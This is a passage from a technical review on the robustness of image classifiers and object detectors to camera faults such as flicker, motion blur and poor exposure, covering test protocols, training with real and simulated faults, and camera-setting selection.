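The most direct evidence comes from a training experiment by Baek and colleagues. Strong software augmentation raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 51.0% to 57.4% on ImageNet-C, a set of images corrupted by software, but its accuracy on ImageNet-ES fell from 49.6% to 49.1%. The test used only 1,000 original pictures, so the half-point fall may be due to chance. Still, judging the model by ImageNet-C would have led someone to expect an improvement on the real photographs that didn't appear.

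The second ResNet-50 in the table of model scores seems to contradict this. It was trained with the same kind of augmentation and averaged 11 points higher than the ordinary version across the manual settings on ImageNet-ES. But it was also trained on a much larger dataset, which could account for the gain.

Im and colleagues also found that changing brightness and colour in software was no substitute for taking photographs at different exposures. They tested seven methods that use altered copies of each picture to help CLIP adapt to it. Adding copies with different brightness and colours lowered the accuracy of all seven methods on the auto exposure photographs in ImageNet-ES, by 0.3 to 8.1 points. One would expect this if the photographs had already lost detail to clipping or darkness.

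These results don't show that software tests are useless, because the software and the camera produced different faults. ImageNet-C covers many kinds, whereas ImageNet-ES mostly varies brightness. A model could easily improve on noise without improving on overexposure, even if the simulated noise were perfect. A fair comparison would start from the original pictures, simulate the exposure of each ImageNet-ES photograph, and check whether a model makes the same mistakes on the simulated and real versions. The dataset contains everything needed for this except a measurement of how the camera and screen respond to light.

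For now, a good score on software corruptions is weak evidence that a model will work well on images from a particular camera. A bad score is more informative if the simulation matches the expected fault, because it shows testers which fault to photograph first. Neither ImageNet-ES nor COCO-O includes real photographs of flicker or rolling-shutter distortion, so testers have to take their own to compare with a simulation.

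### A protocol for one's own test

Suppose a warehouse wants to know whether a detector will find people reliably. The tester begins by listing the conditions it will meet:

- **Cameras:** two models
- **Lamps:** a fluorescent tube, a dimmed LED and a forklift's flashing beacon
- **Speeds:** standing still, walking and riding on a forklift

Crossing the lists gives 2 × 3 × 3 = 18 combinations, or cells. Testing each factor separately would take less work but could miss faults that occur only when factors combine, such as a moving person blurring because a beacon makes one camera lengthen its exposure.

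Within each cell, the tester takes pairs of pictures that differ in a single fault:

| Fault | Picture with the fault | Matching picture without it |
|---|---|---|
| Banding from 100 Hz mains flicker | 2-millisecond exposure | 10-millisecond exposure through a grey filter that passes 20% of the light |
| Rolling-shutter lean | Moving object, very short exposure | Same object standing in the same place, same exposure |
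| Motion blur | Moving object, normal exposure | Same object and speed, shorter exposure with proportionally more light |
| Noise | Single frame | Average of 100 frames |
| Flare | Lamp shining on the lens | Lens shaded from the lamp with a card |

The grey filter keeps the brightness and the photon noise about the same, so the two pictures differ mainly in the bands. The object must stay still for this pair and for the noise and flare pairs. For flare, the tester should also lock the exposure, or the camera may brighten the picture when the card covers the lamp.

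For each pair, the tester counts the people the detector finds in only one of the two pictures. Suppose there are 400 pairs from separate scenes, with one person in each. The detector loses 24 people when the fault is present and gains 6, so recall falls by

(24 − 6) / 400 = 4.5 percentage points.

If the fault had no effect, losses and gains would be equally likely, and a split at least as uneven as 24 to 6 would occur by chance about once in 700 tests. Taking a second clean picture each time shows how many people the detector gains or loses when nothing has changed. If it loses 20 and gains 20 between two clean pictures, its output is unstable even without the fault.

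The test should include sites and cameras that weren't used to train the detector or choose its confidence threshold. If pictures from one warehouse appear in both the training and test sets, the detector may do well because it has learned that warehouse's floor, shelves and lamps. Splitting the pictures at random doesn't prevent this, because neighbouring frames end up in both sets. Whole warehouses have to be reserved for testing, and so do cameras if the detector will have to work with new ones.

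The report should give the result for the worst setting as well as the mean, because the mean can hide a near-total failure. ResNet-50 averaged 50.2% on ImageNet-ES but scored 0.6% at one setting.

However, the worst of many cells usually looks worse than it is. Suppose the true recall is 95% in all 18 cells and the tester photographs 100 people in each. Chance alone will typically give the worst cell a measured recall of about 91%. Testing that cell again with new pictures gives a fairer estimate.

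### How many trials are enough

A detector that makes no mistakes in a test may still have a substantial miss rate. If it misses a person with probability p, the chance of no misses in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

If a detector has no misses in 300 trials, the results support an upper limit of 0.99% on its miss rate. A single miss raises the limit to about 1.6%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a miss.

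These figures apply only to independent trials. At 30 frames a second, 300 consecutive frames last 10 seconds and may show the same person in the same place under the same light. If the detector finds the person in all of the frames or in none, the recording counts as one trial, and one success rules out only miss rates above 95%.

Most recordings fall somewhere in between. If each recording contains m frames and the correlation between the results of two frames from the same recording is ρ, the number of independent trials is approximately

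number of frames / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ).

Ten recordings of 30 frames each, with a correlation of 0.5 between frames in the same recording, are worth 300 / 15.5 = 19 independent trials. If the detector has no misses in these recordings, the tester can conclude only that the miss rate is below about 15%. Moving to a new place with a different person adds a whole trial, which is much more than filming for longer in the same place adds. With flickering lamps, the tester should also restart the camera at random moments, because the bands may stay in the same place throughout a recording.

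Running 300 independent trials in each of the warehouse's 18 cells would take 5,400 trials. The tester can instead start with 50 in each, or 900 in all. A cell without a miss then has a miss rate below about 6%, and the tester can run another 300 trials in each of the cells that had the most misses or where a miss would be most dangerous.

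## Training on real and simulated camera faults

Once a test has shown which faults make a detector miss objects, further training on images with those faults may reduce the misses. Software can produce such images quickly, but they may not look much like what the camera records. Photographs from the camera itself are realistic but take time to collect and label. This section lists the main choices roughly in order of effort.

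| Choice | What it needs | In its favour | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| General augmentation | A few lines of code | Needs no new photographs or labels | May not resemble the fault |
| Simulating the fault | Figures for the camera and lamp | Gives endless variation, usually with the original labels | Leaves out whatever the simulation leaves out |
| Photographs from the target camera | Photography and labelling | Include faults that nobody thought to simulate | Cover only the cameras and lamps used |
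| A model pretrained on broader data | Often a faster computer | May help with many faults at once | Hard to tell which faults its training data covered |

A pretrained model takes little work to try if someone has already published it, but training one from scratch takes far more work than the other three options.

### General augmentation

Augmentation alters training images to add variation to the training data. Basic methods crop the image, flip it or change its colours. AugMix applies random chains of simple changes to several copies of an image and blends the copies. DeepAugment disturbs the internal values of an image-processing network and passes the image through it. Neither AugMix nor DeepAugment imitates a particular camera fault.

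Michaelis and colleagues tested stylising on detectors. Stylising gives each training picture the texture of a randomly chosen painting but leaves the shapes of the objects mostly intact. Networks tend to rely on texture, which many faults damage, and stylising makes texture useless as a clue. The table gives the mAP of Faster R-CNN after three kinds of training. For the last two columns, the detector was trained only on daytime images from BDD100K.

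| Training images | COCO | COCO-C | Cityscapes | Cityscapes-C | BDD100K, day | BDD100K, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.3 | 18.2 | 36.4 | 12.2 | 30.0 | 21.5 |
| Stylised | 21.5 | 14.1 | 28.5 | 14.7 | 24.0 | 16.8 |
| Both | 34.6 | 20.4 | 36.3 | 17.2 | 30.0 | 22.5 |

Training on stylised images alone worked poorly, but adding them to the ordinary training images raised scores on every altered test set. The gain on real night images was only 1 point, about an eighth of the gap between day and night scores. It is still worthwhile because the method needs no new labels and did not lower the daytime score. On COCO, however, it lowered the score on clean images by 1.7 points.

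Simple faults can also serve as augmentation. *Bridging Multimodal Fusion and Expert Routing via Spectral Reliability Descriptors* (2026) reports that adding random blur and noise during training made all three detectors in its test more robust to simulated faults in aerial images of vehicles. With this training, the simplest detector kept 92.0% of its clean mAP@50, while a design that also estimates how reliable its inputs are kept 97.1%, so the detector's design still mattered. The test faults were all simulated and may have resembled the training ones.

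### Whether training on one fault helps with another

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018), Geirhos, Temme and colleagues trained versions of ResNet-50 from scratch on distorted photographs. A network trained on one distortion recognised objects under that distortion better than people did, but it usually improved little on other distortions and sometimes got worse.

They then trained a network on eight distortions at once and tested it on one they had left out, either uniform noise (a random change to every pixel) or salt-and-pepper noise (some pixels turned black or white). Accuracy on the omitted noise was 11 to 14%, compared with about 6% for guessing and over 70% for a network trained on that noise. Training on one kind of noise helped very little with the other, even though the two look similar to people.

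Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, found more transfer and a way to predict it. They described each alteration f by the average change it causes in a classifier's last internal layer. The distance between an augmentation method and a fault is then

distance = smallest value of |f(augmented sample) − average f(fault)|,

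taken over many random samples of the augmentation. They trained small classifiers with 512 combinations of nine simple alterations. For 12 of 15 faults, a shorter distance went clearly with a lower error. For example, blending shifted copies of an image helped against motion blur, which it resembles, while colour changes did not.

This is compatible with the 2018 result if what matters is whether faults look similar to the network rather than to a person, although nobody has tested that explanation on the two kinds of noise. The distance predicted some faults badly, including brightness, so it may be a poor guide to exposure problems.

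Mintun and colleagues also created ten new faults that differed from those in ImageNet-C but were equally hard for an ordinary ResNet-50. The table shows the percentage of wrong labels.

| Added to ordinary training | ImageNet-C | Dissimilar faults |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58.1 | 57.7 |
| Noise in square patches | 49.3 | 56.6 |
| Stylised images | 52.4 | 55.8 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 |

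Training with patches of noise reduced the error by 8.8 points on ImageNet-C but by only 1.1 on the new faults. Combining DeepAugment and AugMix kept more of its benefit, reducing the error by 17.1 points on ImageNet-C and 9.4 on the new faults. A large gain on ImageNet-C may therefore only mean that the augmentation resembles the faults in ImageNet-C. Mintun and colleagues recommend dividing the faults, like the pictures, into separate groups for training, validation and testing.

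Two of their findings support training on a broad mixture of faults. When they trained on both impulse noise (similar to salt-and-pepper) and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it. Adding many unrelated alterations also did little harm, as long as the training images also included one similar to the test fault. A developer who is unsure which fault to expect can therefore include several, each in a modest share of the images.

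### Simulating a particular fault

If similarity matters, a good simulation of the expected fault should help more than general augmentation. The steps described earlier for simulated tests also apply to training.

The best evidence concerns darkness. Pais, Faccio and Clausen (2026), in *Making the Discrete Continuous*, darkened raw images and matched the noise to a model of the sensor. A person detector scored about the same on these images as on real dark ones. It may have missed different people in the two sets, but a crude simulation would probably not have produced such similar scores.

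*Towards a General-Purpose Zero-Shot Synthetic Low-Light Image and Video Pipeline* (2025) describes a small detector, YOLOv11n, trained on simulated darkness and noise and tested on real frames from a Sony camera at its highest ISO setting. The detector had higher average precision at every IoU threshold when trained with the paper's simulation than with the alternatives tested.

*Towards Realistic Low-Light Image Enhancement via ISP Driven Data Modeling* (2025) compares networks that brighten dark pictures before detection. A network trained on darkness simulated in raw image data led to better detection on real photographs than one trained on finished pictures that had been darkened. The two networks also differed in design, which may explain part of the improvement.

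Few comparable results exist for other artefacts. Studies that add a known number of real flicker or glare images to a detector's training set are hard to find, even from 2025 and 2026. In the PaniCar experiments, training on images with artificial emergency lights raised detectors' confidence. Training on rolling-shutter images raised the score in a simulated street, but that experiment changed the labels as well as the shutter.

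Banding would be easy to add to training images. Qu and colleagues built a simulator for flicker-removal software that lets the user set the strength, area and frequency of the flicker, and its output could also be used to train a detector. The bands should vary more in the training images than in the test, and should include the narrow bright bands that PWM lamps produce. To check whether training on one kind of flicker helps with another, a developer could train on mains flicker alone and test on PWM flicker. The final test still needs real photographs, because a detector can learn patterns that appear only in simulated images.

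### Motion blur and the position of the box

Blur raises a question that darkness does not: where is an object that moved during the exposure? Sayed and Brostow, in *Improved Handling of Motion Blur in Online Object Detection*, found that the answer affects training. They compared five kinds of remedy for blur caused by a moving camera, using Faster R-CNN:

- sharpening the image before detection
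- shrinking the image along the direction of the blur
- using general methods for unfamiliar images, such as AugMix
- correcting the boxes in blurred training images
- training separate networks for different kinds of blur

They blurred COCO pictures with simulated camera movements of three kinds, from nearly straight to very shaky, at five exposure lengths. Simple blurring software often treats the original position as the start of the movement. Suppose an object 100 pixels wide smears 60 pixels to the right. Its average position is then 30 pixels to the right of its box, and the IoU between the old box and one at the average position is

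(100 − 30) / (100 + 30) = 0.54.

A slightly longer smear would make the correct box count as a miss. Sayed and Brostow instead centred each movement on the original box. Training without this correction lowered mAP@50 by up to 8 to 10 points on the most blurred images. The motion blur in COCO-C has the same flaw, so scores on it partly reflect misplaced boxes.

They also tried enlarging the boxes to cover the whole smear, which gives a box 160 pixels wide in this example. The better choice depends on the task. A robot that must avoid a person may need the whole area, whereas a system that measures speed needs the average position.

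The next table shows mAP@50 on sharp and blurred versions of three other image sets. Two of the sets use high-speed video to imitate blur, and the third, RealBlur, comes from two cameras with linked shutters.

| Method | GOPRO, sharp / blurred | RealBlur, sharp / blurred | REDS, sharp / blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original detector | 35.9 / 19.6 | 42.4 / 29.0 | 42.0 / 24.4 |
| Sharpening first | 10.6 / 2.2 | 31.5 / 28.8 | 40.6 / 31.8 |
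| AugMix without shifts or rotations | 33.7 / 19.1 | 43.9 / 29.6 | 43.4 / 23.5 |
| Training on all simulated blur | 32.4 / 26.5 | 40.9 / 35.6 | 37.0 / 29.2 |
| Training on short blur, with AugMix | 34.9 / 27.9 | 43.2 / 36.3 | 39.9 / 32.5 |
| Four specialised networks, with AugMix | 34.9 / 28.2 | 43.2 / 36.4 | 39.9 / 32.6 |

Training on blur helped, but training on every kind of blur reduced the score on sharp images by 1.5 to 5 points. Using only short blur in training avoided most of that loss. Sayed and Brostow favour the four specialised networks, with a fifth that chooses between them. But on these sets, the network trained on short blur did almost as well alone, scoring at most 0.3 points lower on blurred images. The specialised networks may be worth using only where blur is severe.

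Centring the movement also mattered less here than on heavily blurred COCO pictures. It added only 0.4 to 1.2 points on the blurred images.

Sharpening nearly matched the best method on REDS but made almost no difference on RealBlur. Its very low scores on GOPRO look like the result of a processing error, because the same method scored 26.7 on another version of the blurred GOPRO images. Sharpening also took about 12 times as long as detection.

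None of the three sets came with boxes, so the reference boxes come from running a stronger detector on the sharp images. The scores therefore measure agreement with that detector, including its mistakes. The simulation also blurs the whole picture equally, which is closer to the blur from a shaking camera than to the blur from a person running past a fixed one.

### Photographs from the target camera

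Training on real photographs avoids the question of whether a simulation is good enough. Baek and colleagues tested this approach by training ResNet-50 further on the 1,000 original pictures that were shown on a screen and photographed to make the validation half of ImageNet-ES. In some runs they replaced half of these pictures with photographs of the screen, leaving out any too distorted to recognise. The test used different pictures and different camera settings.

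*ImageNet-sES* (Kim, Baek and Kim) later repeated the experiment with 800 training pictures. The repeat is useful but not independent, because it comes from the same research group. The table gives the percentage of correct labels, with the repeat in the last column. Every run also included cropping, resizing and flipping.

| Added to training | Clean | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES | ImageNet-ES, repeat |
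|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.8 | 51.0 | 49.6 | 49.6 |
| Basic colour changes | 85.8 | 51.7 | 50.4 | 50.0 |
| Colour changes, AugMix and DeepAugment | 85.5 | 57.4 | 49.1 | 49.6 |
| Real photographs | 86.0 | 51.8 | 55.8 | 55.5 |
| Real photographs and colour changes | 85.8 | 51.4 | 54.5 | 53.9 |
| Real photographs and all of the above | 84.0 | 57.9 | 53.7 | 54.6 |

Strong software augmentation helped on ImageNet-C but not on the real photographs, and the repeat gave the same pattern. In the repeat, though, the drop from adding AugMix and DeepAugment to the colour changes shrank from 1.3 points to about 0.4, so there is little evidence that the two methods did harm.

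Training on real photographs raised accuracy on ImageNet-ES from 49.6% to 55.8% without lowering it on clean pictures, and the repeat experiment found nearly the same gain. Accuracy on ImageNet-C hardly changed. Adding software augmentation to the real photographs gave slightly lower accuracy on ImageNet-ES than using the photographs alone, so someone who knows which camera the model will use should check whether the usual augmentation still helps.

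The main limitation is that the training and test photographs came from the same camera, screen and room. Part of the gain may come from learning the particular colours and faint patterns of that screen as photographed by that camera. Training on one camera's photographs and testing on another's would separate this effect from a general tolerance of bad exposure. The experiment also used a classifier, so it did not directly test box placement or the detection of small objects.

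### Imitating a camera from 200 pictures

ImageNet-ES required so many photographs that few developers could repeat the process for their own camera. Kim, Baek and Kim instead trained CycleGAN to imitate the photographs. This software learns to convert images from one style to another and back, without needing matching pairs of pictures. Converting an image back has to recover the original, which discourages the software from changing the objects.

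The researchers trained a converter for each of the 128 combinations of lighting and camera settings, using 200 pictures taken under that combination. They then ran 800 other pictures through every converter, producing 102,400 imitations. The table compares the gains from replacing half the training pictures with real photographs or with imitations. Gains are in percentage points over training that used neither of these nor software augmentation.

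| Software augmentation | ImageNet-ES, real | ImageNet-ES, imitation | ImageNet-ES Diverse, real | ImageNet-ES Diverse, imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 3.7 |
| Colour changes | 4.3 | 4.4 | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| Colour changes, AugMix and DeepAugment | 5.0 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 4.4 |

On average, training on simulated faults gave about 90% of the benefit of training on real photographs on ImageNet-ES, and 74% on ImageNet-ES Diverse, which consists of photographs of prints. Even training on real photographs raised accuracy on ImageNet-ES Diverse only from about 12% to 18%, because many of the photographs in that set are nearly black.

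Each converter was trained on 200 real photographs, so training all 128 took 25,600. A fairer comparison would be to train the classifier directly on those 25,600 photographs. The imitations may be most useful when a developer already has a large set of labelled images and wants to convert it to the look of a new camera, because the photographs used to train a converter need no labels.

Training on the converters' imitations has hardly been tested. Their versions of driving scenes looked plausible, but were judged only by eye. On CIFAR-100, a set of tiny pictures, training with imitations raised accuracy on software-generated corruptions from 35.2% to 36.7%. Adding them to colour changes raised it from 40.2% to 41.2%, but adding them to the strongest augmentation lowered it from 37.1% to 36.2%. The converters sometimes changed a picture too little or shifted its colours, and they work on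 finished pictures rather than raw data. They also learned only exposure and lighting, so a developer would have to simulate flicker and motion separately.

The repeat also varied the share of training pictures replaced. Accuracy on ImageNet-ES rose steadily as the share grew, but accuracy on ImageNet-C peaked when 25 to 50% of the pictures were replaced and then fell. This seems to conflict with the finding that a few examples of impulse noise were enough. A likely reason for the difference is that 400 replacements spread over 128 combinations give only about three examples of each.

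### Starting from a broader model

A model trained on a very large and varied collection of images may already work well despite the fault. The largest DINOv2 model did far better than ResNet-50 on ImageNet-ES, but it has about 40 times as many parameters. A DINOv2 model with 90 million parameters, three to four times as many as ResNet-50, still labelled 74.5% of the auto exposure shots correctly, more than twice ResNet-50's share. Trying one of the smaller DINOv2 models is sensible before starting a large photography project.

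Further training can undo this advantage. *DarkDriving* (2026), a dataset of matching day and night driving images, includes a test of the detector YOLOv11 on cars at night. The version trained on COCO scored an AP of 0.316 at IoU 0.5, but after further training on the dataset's daytime images, it scored 0.166. Although the new images showed the right kind of scene, the detector probably became too specialised in daytime driving. Anyone who trains a detector further on images from one site should include images taken in that site's bad lighting, or at least test the original model alongside the new one.

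### A working procedure

The warehouse from the earlier test can serve as an example again. Suppose its detector misses too many people when the lamps flicker.

1. **Collect failures.** Save frames in which the detector lost a person it had found a moment before, and add frames chosen at random. Tracking alone won't reveal a person the detector never found. Include faulty frames with nobody in them.
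2. **Label from the clean partner.** Photograph a still scene with and without the fault from the same tripod, draw the boxes on the clean picture, and copy them to the faulty one. For moving objects, decide first whether the box should show the average position or the whole smear.
3. **Choose the mix.** Try several shares of faulty images and compare them on validation pictures.
4. **Hold out whole cameras and lamps.** Train five times, each time leaving out one of the two cameras or one of the three lamps, and test on whatever was left out. Then train the final model on all of them.
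5. **Check clean accuracy.** Run the old and new models on ordinary pictures, and choose the confidence threshold again, because further training may shift the scores.
6. **Retest.** Take new pairs of pictures and run both models on them, since chance probably contributed to the worst results last time.

For step 3, suppose there are 10,000 ordinary images and 500 faulty ones. If the model sees each faulty image five times for every pass through the ordinary ones, the share of faulty images is

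2,500 / (10,000 + 2,500) = 20%.

Showing the same 500 pictures more often may lead the model to memorise them, so simulated images are a better way to fill a larger share of the training data. *Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles* (2026) describes a way to find how many real images to add. It compares a detector trained on daytime images with versions trained further on simulated night images alone, on simulated images plus a few real ones, and on a full set of real night images. It gives the number of real images as a percentage of the simulated set, so 5% would mean adding 400 real images to 8,000 simulated ones. If adding 400 works nearly as well as using the full real set, the developer can stop collecting real images.

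### Common mistakes

**Leakage between training and test pictures.** A clean picture and its faulty partner show the same person in the same place, so both must go into the same set, whether training or test. Simulation can also cause leakage if a converter was trained on photographs from the held-out camera. The detector has then indirectly trained on that camera, and the test no longer measures how it would handle a new one.

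Copying boxes from a clean picture to a version with a simulated fault can leave a box around a person hidden by a black band. Training then penalises the detector for missing someone who isn't visible. The detector can improve only by guessing from the surroundings, which is likely to cause false alarms. Deleting the box is also risky, because it may teach the detector that faint people are background. A better option is to mark the area to be ignored, so that training neither rewards nor penalises a detection there.

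Generated night images that keep their daytime boxes need the same check. Baek and colleagues found that models sometimes recognised photographs that were difficult for people, so people are not perfect judges. For borderline cases, it is worth training with and without the boxes and comparing misses and false alarms.

**Learning one lamp's pattern.** A detector trained only on bands from a 100 Hz lamp may fail under a 120 Hz lamp, whose bands are closer together, or under a PWM lamp. If most banded training pictures show people and most clean ones show empty aisles, the detector may also learn to report a person wherever there are bands. Photographing the same scenes with and without people under every lamp removes that correlation. Testing under a lamp left out of training shows whether the detector also works with flicker it wasn't trained on.

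## Adjusting the camera, repairing images and checking them in use

Training cannot teach a detector to find a lamp that was dark throughout the exposure, or the outline of a white van against the sky when the sensor clipped both the van and the sky. With a different setting, the camera may record the lamp and the outline, so adjusting the camera is usually the best first step. Software can repair some of the remaining faults, and checks during use can warn when an image is still unreliable.

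### Matching the exposure to the lamp

Bands disappear when the exposure lasts a whole number of flicker cycles. Qu and colleagues took the flicker-free pictures in their dataset this way, using exposures of 1/50 or 1/60 of a second and adjusting the ISO to keep the brightness the same. A camera sold in both 50 Hz and 60 Hz countries could use 9.1 milliseconds, which is between the 10 milliseconds that suit a 100 Hz lamp and the 8.33 that suit a 120 Hz lamp. If the lamp's brightness follows a sine wave, this leaves about 10% of the ripple at 100 Hz and 8% at 120 Hz.

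Matched exposure can cause motion blur. During a 10-millisecond exposure, a person 0.6 metres wide who walks sideways at 1.5 metres a second moves 1.5 centimetres, or 2.5% of that width. A car 4.5 metres long at 50 km/h moves 14 centimetres, or 3% of its length. But a camera on a car at 100 km/h moves 28 centimetres, which smears a signpost 10 centimetres wide over nearly three times its width. Matched exposure so suits fixed indoor cameras much better than cameras on fast vehicles. Some cameras have a circuit that detects flicker and lengthens the exposure automatically, and Qu and colleagues point out that this causes the same blur.

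A matched exposure can also let in too much light. Indoors, lengthening the exposure from 2 to 10 milliseconds collects five times as much light, which a lower ISO or a narrower aperture can usually offset. The surveillance camera that used a 32-microsecond exposure in full sun would collect about 310 times as much light at 10 milliseconds. A grey filter strong enough to compensate would leave almost nothing visible at night.

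Flashing emergency lights call for a short exposure instead, because longer exposures made the detector's confidence less steady in the PaniCar experiments. A warehouse with flickering tubes and a forklift beacon may therefore have to choose between a 2-millisecond exposure, which produces banding, and a 10-millisecond exposure, which makes the detector react more strongly to the beacon. Replacing the tubes with flicker-free lamps avoids the choice, because the camera can then use the short exposure without banding. This may be the cheapest solution in a building with a few dozen lamps, but it is no use on a public road.

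### Sensors that reduce flicker, lean and clipping

Kühr and colleagues say that many car sensors already have a mode that reduces LED flicker. The methods are often proprietary and built into the chip, so adding one to an existing product usually takes a lot of work. However, a separate component can also do the processing.

The main difficulty for such a sensor is collecting light for about 11 milliseconds in daylight, long enough to catch a pulse from any lamp at 90 Hz or above, without saturating its pixels. One way is to give each pixel a second, much less sensitive light-sensing element. The more sensitive element takes a short, sharp picture, while the other collects light for long enough to catch the lamp's pulse. The less sensitive element's picture is noisier and has more motion blur, so a moving lamp may look smeared even though the car around it is sharp. Buyers should still test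 the mode with the lamps the camera will record, since chip makers often keep their methods secret.

A global shutter removes the bands and the lean of moving objects, but PWM lamps can still vanish from the image. Global-shutter cameras may also have fewer pixels, which is why Dyrmann and colleagues chose a rolling shutter for their roadside photographs.

A rolling shutter with a faster readout is a compromise. If the example camera read its 1,080 rows in 4 milliseconds instead of 16.2, objects would lean a quarter as much. The bands from a 100 Hz lamp would be 2,700 rows apart, so each picture would contain 40% of a flicker cycle. Its brightness would change gradually from top to bottom instead of forming distinct stripes. That is probably easier for a detector, though nobody seems to have measured it.

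Multi-exposure modes reduce clipping. Kühr and colleagues used high-dynamic-range imaging on their own test equipment to reduce the effect of a light shining into the camera. But these modes also produce ghost images around moving objects and, on some cameras, very dark pictures under pulsing lamps. A mode that works well with steady headlamps therefore needs a separate test with pulsing ones.

### How much a better setting can help

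How accurately models label the photographs in ImageNet-ES depends heavily on the camera's settings. ResNet-50 labelled 32.2% of them correctly under auto exposure and 80.1% at the best manual setting. Across the eleven models that Baek and colleagues tested, the best setting raised accuracy by 9.9 to 47.9 percentage points over auto exposure. EfficientNet-B0, which has 5 million parameters, scored 83.8% at its best setting, higher than the 79.1% that OpenCLIP scored under auto exposure with more than a hundred times as many parameters.

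These figures are upper bounds, because the researchers chose the best setting using the test pictures. Chance probably inflates the 80.1% only slightly, since several other settings of similar brightness scored about 79%. A more serious limitation is that the best setting fits one screen in one dark room. With the same camera setting, switching the ceiling lamps on or off changed a model's accuracy by up to 18.2 points. The figures also depend on how badly auto exposure performed in that room, so a camera in an evenly lit place has less to gain.

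When the camera is fixed and the light is constant, the installer can still get much of this benefit with little work. The installer photographs some labelled scenes at several settings, chooses the setting at which the detector finds the most objects without too many false alarms, and checks it on new scenes. A few settings are enough, because brightness mattered most in ImageNet-ES. The installer can fix the exposure time at 10 milliseconds to suit the lamps and vary only the ISO. The test scenes should include small and distant objects, which are more sensitive to noise.

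If auto exposure works badly in changing light, setting the exposure from a different part of the picture may be enough to fix it. For example, a camera above a loading door can set its exposure from the floor where people walk and ignore the sky outside. The sky may then clip, which does no harm unless something important appears against it.

### Choosing settings without labels

Lens, a system that Baek and colleagues published in 2025, chooses a setting for each scene without knowing the right answer. It photographs the scene at several settings, runs the model on every photograph, and keeps the one for which the model's highest confidence in any label is greatest:

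chosen setting = the setting with the greatest maximum confidence.

The model itself doesn't change. The table gives the percentage of correct labels from ResNet-50, which scored 86.0% on the original pictures.

| How the setting was chosen | ImageNet-ES (screen) | ImageNet-ES Diverse (prints) |
|---|---|---|
| Auto exposure | 32.1 | 17.6 |
| At random from the 27 manual settings | 50.4 | 12.0 |
| One fixed setting for every model and both datasets | 49.5 | 38.2 |
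| Lens | 78.6 | 43.3 |
| Correct if any of the 27 photographs gives the right label | 92.4 | 63.1 |

Lens was far better than auto exposure on both sets. On the screen photographs, it still scored slightly below the 80.1% from the best single setting for that screen, so an installer who can test a few settings in advance may not need it. Its advantage is that it can adjust when the scene changes. A single setting that had to suit both the screen and the prints did no better on the screen than a randomly chosen setting.

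The last row of the table overstates the room for improvement, because a model that gets 27 attempts at each picture will sometimes give the right label by luck. But part of the gap between that row and Lens comes from the model's overconfidence, a limitation Baek and colleagues acknowledge. If the model is very confident in a wrong answer for one photograph, Lens will choose that photograph over the other 26.

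The reported speed is also optimistic. Lens needs 2.41 seconds to take all 27 photographs, and Baek and colleagues reduced this to 0.16 seconds by using only the 18 fastest settings. These figures equal the sums of the exposure times (nine exposures of 1/1000 of a second and nine of 1/60 add up to 0.16 seconds), so they leave out the time a camera needs to change its settings and read the sensor. An ordinary video camera recording 30 frames a second, with one setting per frame, would need at least 0.6 seconds for 18 settings, long enough for a walking person to move 0.9 metres.

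Using only the fastest settings barely changed ResNet-18's score on the screen photographs, from 73.8% to 73.7%. On the prints, its score fell from 34.6% to 25.1%, probably because prints often need the long exposures that this method leaves out. Short exposures also make bands stronger. Under a flickering lamp, Lens could choose a setting because one photograph was taken when the lamp was brightest, and the next photograph at that setting might be dark. A cautious version would take several photographs at each setting and compare the settings by their worst photographs.

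Im and colleagues designed a similar method for vision-language models such as CLIP, first released in December 2025. It avoids relying on one confident photograph:

1. The camera photographs the scene at several settings.
2. Software makes altered copies of each photograph and keeps the ones CLIP is most confident about.
3. The method compares the average and spread of CLIP's internal features for these copies with those for ordinary ImageNet pictures, and keeps the photographs that match best.
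4. It discards the copies whose labels are most uncertain and takes a vote among the rest.

CLIP labelled 49.0% of the screen photographs correctly under auto exposure, 82.5% with Lens and 87.9% with the new method. On the prints, the scores were 37.7%, 61.1% and 67.3%. Some of the improvement over Lens comes from voting and altered copies, which other methods also use. When the researchers combined Lens with existing methods for improving CLIP, the best results were 84.9% on the screen photographs and 65.2% on the prints. The new method beat these by 2 to 3 points, which is a fairer estimate of its gain. With only six photographs per scene, it still scored 86.7% on the screen photographs and 63.8% on the prints.

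Im and colleagues recommend their method for tasks that need precision in static scenes, such as inspection or surveillance. A moving object would be in a different place in each photograph, which is a serious problem for a detector that has to place a box, though it matters little when the photographs are only used to vote on one label.

Neither method has detection scores. Baek and colleagues tried Lens with two detectors on a few pictures of dogs, choosing the photograph with the highest average confidence, counting only boxes above 0.6. This measure can favour a worse photograph. Suppose the detector finds three people at one setting, with confidences of 0.90, 0.70 and 0.65, and only the first of them at another. The averages are 0.75 and 0.90, so Lens would choose the setting at which the detector missed two people. Adding up the confidences would avoid this error but would favour photographs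 with false alarms. A more reliable method is to place a mannequin or another known object in the scene and compare how well the detector finds it at each setting.

### Removing flicker from several frames

When the camera has to use a short exposure, software can try to remove the bands afterwards. A single frame is often not enough, because a dark band can look like a shadow and may contain too little detail to restore. Several frames help because rows that are dark in one may be bright in the next.

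Qu and colleagues trained a network called Restormer to take three nearby frames and produce a clean version of one of them. They trained it first on simulated flicker and then on real flickering photographs and versions with moving people added. To measure the result, they used the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which compares the repaired picture with the flicker-free one pixel by pixel:

PSNR = 20 × log10(255 / typical error),

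where the typical error is the root mean square difference in brightness levels. The last column of the table is calculated from the scores.

| Frames used | PSNR (decibels) | Gain over one frame | Typical error (levels out of 255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.3 | – | 11.0 |
| 2 | 30.3 | 2.95 | 7.8 |
| 3 | 30.6 | 3.32 | 7.5 |

The second frame gives most of the improvement, and the third adds only 0.37 decibels. (Qu and colleagues report a gain of 2.59 for two frames, which does not match their scores.) In one of their examples, however, only the three-frame version restored a lamp that had gone dark. Extra frames need almost no extra computation, because the network combines them at the start.

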